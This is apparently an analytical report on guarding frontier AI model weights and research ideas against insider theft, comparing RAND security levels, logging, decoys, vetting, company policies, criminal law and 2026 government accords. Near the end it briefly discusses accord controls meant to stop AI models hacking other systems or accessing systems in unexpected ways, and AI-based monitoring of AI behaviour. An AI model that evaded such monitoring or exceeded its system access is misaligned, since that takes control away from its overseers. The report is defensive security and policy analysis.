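A cap on network transfers doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Companies at SL3 therefore disable USB ports for unapproved devices and search the premises for unauthorised equipment about once a month. At SL4, nobody may bring a phone, laptop or memory stick near the machines that hold the weights. The company also seals or removes the USB ports on those machines and removes hardware they don't need, such as cameras, speakers and wireless modules. At SL5, it inspects all equipment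 on the isolated network about once a week.

These rules target the method Williams used to carry files out of his employer's offices, a portable drive. Most researchers work with the weights remotely, so they would hardly notice the rules at SL3. Technicians would notice them more. At SL5, they could not connect an outside device to diagnose a fault, even if an important service was down, and they could never work on the system alone. The remaining risk comes from people allowed to move equipment in and out, including those who replace failed drives.

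### Logging and decoys

Logs alone can't stop someone from copying the weights, but the company can use them to decide when to cut a connection or withdraw someone's access. At SL1 the company records which account opened the weights and when. At SL2 it records every sensitive action in a log that staff can add to but not edit. At SL3 software looks for unusual activity, such as a sudden increase in outgoing data, and people check samples. At SL4 the log sits behind a one-way hardware link so that even an administrator can't rewrite it, and any communication that doesn't match a known, legitimate pattern sets off an alert.

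Someone who works with the weights every day is hard to catch this way, because one more access looks like ordinary work. Hardened interfaces help here too, because if nobody normally downloads the weights, any large download is suspicious, whoever makes it.

A company can also use decoys. It puts a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, and an alarm goes off if anyone opens it. Few employees should know where the decoys are. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but reports that many experts consider them ineffective. Decoys are more likely to catch someone who is exploring the network than an engineer who already knows where the real file is.

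RAND also wants companies to tell employees about the monitoring, hoping this will deter theft. Monitoring reduces researchers' privacy and takes up their time when they have to explain false alarms. An alert is also little use if it reaches the security team after the whole file has left. A cap on outgoing data gives the team time to respond.

### Vetting and insider-threat teams

Vetting tries to identify the few people who should not have access, while the controls discussed so far apply to everyone who has it. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and a thorough screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights would go through something like the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. A separate programme, comparable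 to the US government's policy on insider threats, would cover everyone else with access to the company's internal systems.

Screening for a rare crime produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in a thousand would steal, and that a test catches 90 percent of future thieves and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 55 innocent people for every thief it caught. A company can reasonably start a conversation with someone the test flags, but it would lose many good engineers if it dismissed everyone flagged. RAND says that the predictive value of integrity tests is unclear, although some seem to deter misconduct.

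Colleagues may be a better source of warnings. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Employees can report such concerns to an insider-threat team, which looks into them. RAND also suggests telling staff that the company will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, and having them sign a statement about it.

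Vetting is least effective against someone who was honest when hired but changed later, or whose family has since been threatened. At SL5, companies would give employees who handle sensitive material physical protection and support from counterintelligence specialists. This is one of the few measures that would make such a threat less likely to succeed, and employees might welcome it more than another background check.

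No single control covers every insider, so RAND recommends independent layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To test the layers at SL3, the company hires skilled outsiders, gives them an ordinary employee's credentials and asks them to try to reach the weights.

### What the companies say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it had not ruled out that the model could significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights, a rule that staff computers run only approved software, and "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth. Working out those limits also forced the company to learn how data was leaving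 its systems. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before somebody noticed.

Anthropic's October 2024 plans, recorded in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), include temporary access that an employee must justify and a colleague must approve, a prompt from a hardware security key, research tools that do not expose the weights, and decoy weights. The company said many of the listed measures were already in place.

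But the standard is not meant to stop the insiders who matter most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in the same month as the release, covers only "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without even temporary access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as a sophisticated insider, whatever their skills. Version 2.2 excludes both sophisticated insiders and those whom a state has compromised, while the previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change minor, but the standard no longer covers the engineer in this report's running example, who copies a checkpoint that the job gave them access to.

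Anthropic still had controls on such employees, although it had not committed to being able to stop them. Two-party authorisation applies to these employees, and the company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, the industry recommendations call for security roughly in line with SL4, and for ensuring that even malicious employees with the highest level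 of access, up to the chief executive, get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone, because less careful competitors would then set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it is less convincing when applied to insiders, since a company can protect its own weights whatever its rivals do, though the cost may slow it down.

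Anthropic's own plans are more modest but have dates. According to its public roadmap, as updated in October, Anthropic (2026) aims by January 1, 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. By July 2027, it hopes to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, though these lacked the physical security that a real isolated network would need. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists an analysis of confidential computing for all stages of model development as an earlier candidate project, but it was not one of the two that the company chose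 in April.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. For models that could substantially help with a biological or cyber attack, it recommends only SL2, which doesn't cover insiders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires strong security for models that reach its "High" category of capability. It describes the measures only in general terms, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, so a reader can't tell how many employees could copy the weights.

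Outsiders can check little of this. Companies have good reason to be vague, because a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. Anthropic removes such details from its public roadmap but shows the full version to its full-time employees and its board. Even a summary of results from tests by outsiders with employee credentials would be much better evidence than a list of controls.

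### Why know-how is harder to lock up

A company that did all this would protect its weights far better than its ideas. An explanation of a new training method might take a thousand words, or about six kilobytes. Under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, transferring a terabyte of weights out would take 285 years, but transferring the explanation would take less than a minute. An insider could also memorize the explanation, or carry it out on a recorder like the one found at OpenAI.

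Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors for such insights. Most come from the earlier report on weights, but six are new, including surveillance from inside or outside the building, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. The experts thought even the least capable class of attacker could realistically get information from a former employee, perhaps just over a friendly lunch. Many of the leaks they worried about were accidental, such as an employee saying too much at a conference.

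How hard an insight is to protect depends on how compact it is, how many people need it, where it is kept and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Valuable insights are not necessarily easier to protect, because some of the most important ideas are also the shortest. For example, the report says that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

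Hardened interfaces don't protect ideas either, because engineers have to understand a training method to use it, whereas they can use weights without reading them. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At the second of the new levels, teams informally limit sensitive work to people who need it. At the third, the company defines formal compartments and labels documents by sensitivity. At the fourth, it separates the compartments cryptographically, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. At the fifth, it bars anyone from belonging to two of the most sensitive compartments and ends remote work on protected insights, and some employees might live on site.

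These restrictions intrude on people's lives much more than a rule about USB ports does, and they could damage the research they are meant to protect. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, which compartments prevent. The experts disagreed on whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks. A company could reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest.

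A stolen idea takes longer to use than stolen weights, but it can improve every model that the thief trains afterwards. An idea keeps its value until competitors discover it independently, which can take years or only weeks. Guarding the short-lived secrets may therefore not be worth the disruption.

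## How does the law compare with technical controls?

An engineer who tries to copy a checkpoint faces the company's technical controls immediately and a court months or years later, if at all. The law and technical controls also differ in which insiders they can stop, how anyone would notice a failure, who pays for them, and how they affect people who never meant to steal.

### Stopping the copy or punishing it

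A cap on outgoing data slows a thief down whatever the thief believes about it, but criminal law can prevent the copying only if the thief is deterred by the prospect of prison. Once the file has left, prosecutors can punish the thief and sometimes recover a copy, but they can't make the information secret again. In Linwei Ding's case, Google eventually detected the copying, reported it and testified at an 11-day trial, but the material was still gone, as The Next Web observes.

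A company can test a technical control without losing anything. It can give hired testers an employee's login, see how far they get, and fix whatever let them through. A legislature can't test the deterrent effect of a longer sentence this way, and finds out that it failed to deter someone only if that person steals the weights and the owner notices. Controls can also fail unnoticed, because an engineer who evades the logs leaves them looking normal, but regular testing limits how long a company relies on a control that doesn't work.

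Technical controls require a company to pay for equipment and security staff every year, and its researchers lose hours waiting for approvals. Taxpayers pay for most of a prosecution, so it costs the company little money, although its employees may have to testify and its secrets may come out in court. Ding's prosecution took two years and eight months from the FBI's search of his home to his sentencing.

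Technical controls take a little time and privacy from many innocent people, while a mistaken prosecution does enormous harm to one person and can frighten many others. A company can clear up a false alarm in an afternoon, but prosecutors took months to drop the charges against Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist they had accused over a misread blueprint. A control that applies to everyone with the same access also avoids picking suspects by ancestry, though the people who follow up its alerts may still do so.

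### Which insiders can each one stop?

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the cases and research described earlier, not measurements.

| Kind of insider | Threat of prosecution | Technical controls | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee moving to a rival or founding a company | Fairly strong, because a conviction would ruin the new career | Strong, because this person usually acts alone | The employee takes know-how instead |
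| Seller | Moderate, because a high price can outweigh the risk | Strong against junior staff, weaker against managers | The thief runs the investigation, as Peter Williams did |
| Recruit of a foreign state | Weak if the recruit plans to leave the country | Moderate, because the state can supply money, tools and expertise | The state recruits the second approver too |
| Person under coercion | Weak, and it may discourage a confession | Fairly strong, because the person can truthfully say they can't do it alone | The blackmailer turns to a colleague |
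| Discloser | Weak against someone who accepts prison, better against someone who wants to stay anonymous | Strong, because few disclosers have expert help | The discloser publishes documents instead |

The effectiveness of technical controls varies less than the law's from one type of insider to another because it doesn't depend on what the insider wants. But these controls work only on machines the company manages, whereas a court could in principle punish someone like the Mistral leaker wherever the copy was stored. The law also covers documents and know-how, which are much harder to secure than weights.

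### A simple model of expected thefts

A rough formula shows how the two combine:

thefts per year = people with access × yearly chance that one person tries × share not deterred × share not blocked

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people have access to the weights and that, without deterrence, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to take them in a given year.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Thefts per year | Average gap between thefts |
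|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 0.001 | 1 | 1 year |
| The law deters half | 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Controls block nine in ten | 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Both | 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| Both, with access cut to 50 people | 50 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.0025 | 400 years |

Because the factors multiply, deterring half the thieves halves the thefts however good the controls are. But the law prevents fewer thefts as the controls improve. It prevents one theft every two years with no controls, but only one every 400 years if controls block nine attempts in ten and only 50 people have access.

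The figure of 400 years is far too optimistic, because the formula treats all insiders as alike. Suppose that a tenth of the attempts come from determined recruits of a foreign state, whom neither prison nor the controls would stop. With both safeguards and 1,000 people, the company now expects

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.145

thefts a year, or one about every seven years instead of every 20. Cutting access to 50 people may not help much either, because a foreign intelligence service would simply try to recruit one of the 50. If it succeeded as often as before, the company would expect a theft about every ten years.

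The formula also holds only if deterrence and blocking work independently. The people who fear prison most may be cautious amateurs whom the controls would have stopped anyway. In the extreme case, the controls would have blocked everyone the law deters. One planned theft in ten then succeeds with or without the law, so deterrence prevents no additional thefts.

People can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and nobody investigates the failures, someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting the file. A control that blocks attempts protects the company much better if somebody also notices them and removes the person responsible. The 950 people who lost access in the last row still work in the building, and some could borrow a colleague's login.

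The combination is stronger than the formula suggests, because good controls can make a modest legal threat large enough to deter. In the earlier example based on Gary Becker's model of crime, an engineer valued the expected penalty at about $150,000. If that engineer could sell the weights for a million dollars and was sure of getting them out, the penalty would be too small to matter. If the controls left only a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected gain would fall to $100,000, less than the expected penalty. Failure wouldn't necessarily bring a lighter sentence, since an attempt carries the same maximum as a completed theft.

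### How security measures help prosecutors

Police rarely discover that an insider has copied a file, so they depend on the employer to notice the theft and supply records that prove it. The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, shows how much a company can contribute. Besides the camera footage, prosecutors cite repeated queries in a productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars, according to the Justice Department release summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI's security staff also opened the unattended bag and allegedly found his wallet and identity card beside the second recorder. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and a jury may interpret the evidence differently, but prosecutors would have had little to present without the company's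 work.

Logs also have to be admissible and credible in court. Since 2017, federal rules have let a qualified person authenticate machine-generated records in writing, so the company may not need to send a witness just to introduce a log. The defence can still argue that somebody altered it, which is a serious concern if the accused or a hostile colleague had administrator rights. Storing logs so that no administrator can rewrite them largely removes that concern.

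Some charges also depend on the company's security measures. If a company left a checkpoint open to everyone, a trade-secret charge could fail the reasonable-measures test. Under *Van Buren*, a technical barrier is just as important to a computer-fraud charge. An access restriction can therefore stop most employees from taking the weights and also help convict someone who gets around it.

Two-person approval also helps prosecutors. A thief who needs a colleague's approval to copy the weights has to invent a reason. The colleague can then testify about the lie, which could itself support a charge of wire fraud.

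Controls can also give investigators time. The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after staff found the recorder. A cap of one megabit per second would have let out less than a tenth of a terabyte in that time.

### What the law adds to security

A company can search its own network and laptops but not an engineer's home, phone or personal cloud account. Federal law generally forbids email and storage providers to hand over the contents of a customer's account to a private party, even one with a civil subpoena. Investigators can get those contents with a warrant, and can tell the provider to preserve the account while they apply for one. If the provider is subject to American jurisdiction, the warrant also covers data on its foreign servers. These powers may be the only way to find a stolen copy before the thief passes it on, but they are far less useful if the thief chose a provider in a country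 that won't cooperate.

The law also makes two-person approval harder to defeat. A thief who needs an accomplice has to reveal the plan to someone who can go to the police. Both also know that a colleague who agrees at first may later report the plan in exchange for leniency. Without the threat of a conspiracy charge, the colleague would have less reason to refuse and less to gain by reporting the plan.

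Sanctions can make a competitor less willing to buy stolen weights, which no technical control does. The law firm Steptoe notes that when the United States sanctions a foreign company for benefiting from trade-secret theft, it can also sanction the chief executive and board members personally. Steptoe advises foreign companies to be careful about new employees who might bring a former employer's secrets. It also expects the government to use the law regularly, because officials must report to Congress every year. An executive who isn't worried about a fine on the company may still worry about being personally banned from entering the United States. But sanctions threaten only companies and people with something to lose in the United States.

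Vetting depends on the law too. An employer that checks a candidate's background can find a conviction, but not a theft that the previous employer settled privately. A company that settles to avoid bad publicity therefore makes it easier for the thief to get another job with access to model weights. The law also restricts how employers can screen their staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private companies from giving employees lie-detector tests, except in narrow circumstances such as an investigation into a particular loss. Companies probably lose little from this restriction, because any test for a rare crime would flag many innocent people.

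### Do companies rely on prosecutors instead of paying for security?

AI companies are unlikely to spend less on security because taxpayers fund investigators and prisons, although a householder on a heavily policed street might. Prosecutions are too rare to rely on, and the victim recovers very little even when one succeeds. Many companies keep thefts quiet, which they presumably wouldn't do if they relied on prosecutors. The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets, so a company with no security may have no case.

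Companies may still spend too little, for a reason that has nothing to do with prosecutors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of a dangerous model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. A set of new controls would cost $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 1 percent. The developer's expected saving is

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

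which doesn't justify the expense. The expected saving for everyone, including the developer, is $100 million, which does. A company that looks only at its own accounts would reject controls that are well worth having.

RAND raised a similar concern in 2024, warning that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. It also judged that, if AI systems became much more capable within a few years, adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. This is evidence that companies underinvest in security, but not that the threat of prosecution causes them to. Showing that would require evidence that companies spend less as prosecution becomes more likely, and the effect would be hard to detect because there have been so few prosecutions.

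The reasonable-measures requirement could weaken security if companies treated it as a target, because the security needed to win a case like Ding's might be far less than what it would take to stop the theft.

The worry about relying on prosecutors may apply more to legislators. Raising the maximum sentence costs a government almost nothing in the year the law passes and offends no powerful industry, while a security requirement brings immediate complaints about cost. Legislators who want to be seen acting against AI theft therefore have good reason to choose longer sentences, even if they prevent fewer thefts.

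### Five proposals

**A specific offence for taking frontier weights** could spare prosecutors from arguing over whether the file was a trade secret, and could cover someone who posted the weights without wanting anybody to profit. Congress has done something similar with dangerous pathogens by making it a crime to knowingly possess one on a federal list without the required registration, whatever the person's intent. The main objection is that most thieves who act for money or a foreign state already face ten years or more, so the new offence would matter mainly for people who publish the weights, who are among the hardest insiders to deter. It might still be worth passing if Congress protected whistleblowers.

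The case for **longer sentences** is the weakest. Judges seldom impose sentences near the current maximum, and most research finds that severity deters less than the chance of getting caught. In the model with 1,000 people and both safeguards, if doubling the maximum raised the share of thieves deterred from 50 to 55 percent, expected thefts would fall from 0.05 a year to 0.045. Instead raising the share of attempts blocked from 90 to 95 percent would cut them to 0.025. A higher maximum would help prosecutors get guilty pleas and cooperation, but it would also pressure innocent defendants to plead guilty rather than risk a trial.

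**Mandatory reporting of thefts** would address one of the main reasons thieves avoid prison. In the earlier example, owners noticed half of all thefts and reported a fifth of those, and a thief's chance of prison was about one in 58. If owners reported every theft they noticed, that chance would rise to about one in 12. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the exfiltration of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The pending U.S. House bill on model theft, as introduced, would have officials consult companies whose models had been targets, but the companies could decline.

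A reporting duty may reward companies for not looking for thefts, since they can't report what they haven't noticed. If owners noticed only 30 percent of thefts as a result, a thief's chance of prison would be about one in 19, which is still three times the original risk. Congress could weaken the incentive not to look by requiring companies to keep access logs and letting them report confidentially.

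**Government help with vetting** could give companies information they can't obtain themselves, such as a candidate's contacts with a foreign intelligence service. American nuclear plants already send the FBI the fingerprints of people who need unescorted access, and the FBI checks them for a criminal record. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes a passage from President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security that instead calls for government and industry to harden systems against "external threats" and to protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Officials could read the second aim to include insiders, since an adversary can recruit an employee.

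Government vetting could easily go wrong. Officials might warn a company about an engineer without sharing their evidence, leaving the engineer unable to respond. Requiring full security clearances would be even worse for the industry, because they normally require American citizenship and many AI researchers are not citizens. A narrower scheme seems better. The FBI could check criminal records and warn companies about particular recruiters, and anyone who lost access because of information from the government could appeal.

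Required security standards would directly address the gap between a company's losses from a theft and everyone else's. They would also address Anthropic's complaint that a careful developer falls behind less careful competitors. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", but it lets each developer decide how much security is enough.

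The strongest objection to requiring technical controls by law is that experts disagree on the details. RAND's experts disagreed about data caps and how many people need access, and a rule that names particular tools could be out of date before it took effect. A regulator could instead set the result it wants and test for it. Nuclear plants, for example, have to defend against an attack that includes help from an insider, and inspectors have tested their guards with mock assaults. An equivalent rule for AI might require that no single employee, however senior, be able to export a frontier model's weights, and outside testers with real employee credentials would try to do it. These tests would cost money and need skilled examiners, who are scarce, but each company could choose how to meet the requirement.

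### Do the 2026 commitments cover insiders?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They promised four layers of "controls and audits", but the wording, reproduced almost in full in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), mentions neither theft by employees nor the security of weights. The first layer is internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models don't hack into other systems. The other three layers are an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, which check that those controls work.

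In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* again describes controls on models, which must not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

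The standards don't currently cover insiders, but the companies could still add them. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), noted that nobody had fully defined the "critical areas" the controls must monitor, which leaves the choice largely to the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets AI developers decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though its signatories accept that legislators may eventually turn the measures into law.

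Some of the promised controls could incidentally help against insiders. If a company prevents its AI agents from sending data to unapproved servers, an engineer can't use an agent to send the weights to one. But the engineer could still copy the weights without an agent, and an auditor who examined only the models' behaviour would have no reason to ask how many people could do that.

Unlike the American accord, the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and to include insiders among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed that chapter, so they have already accepted this duty in Europe.
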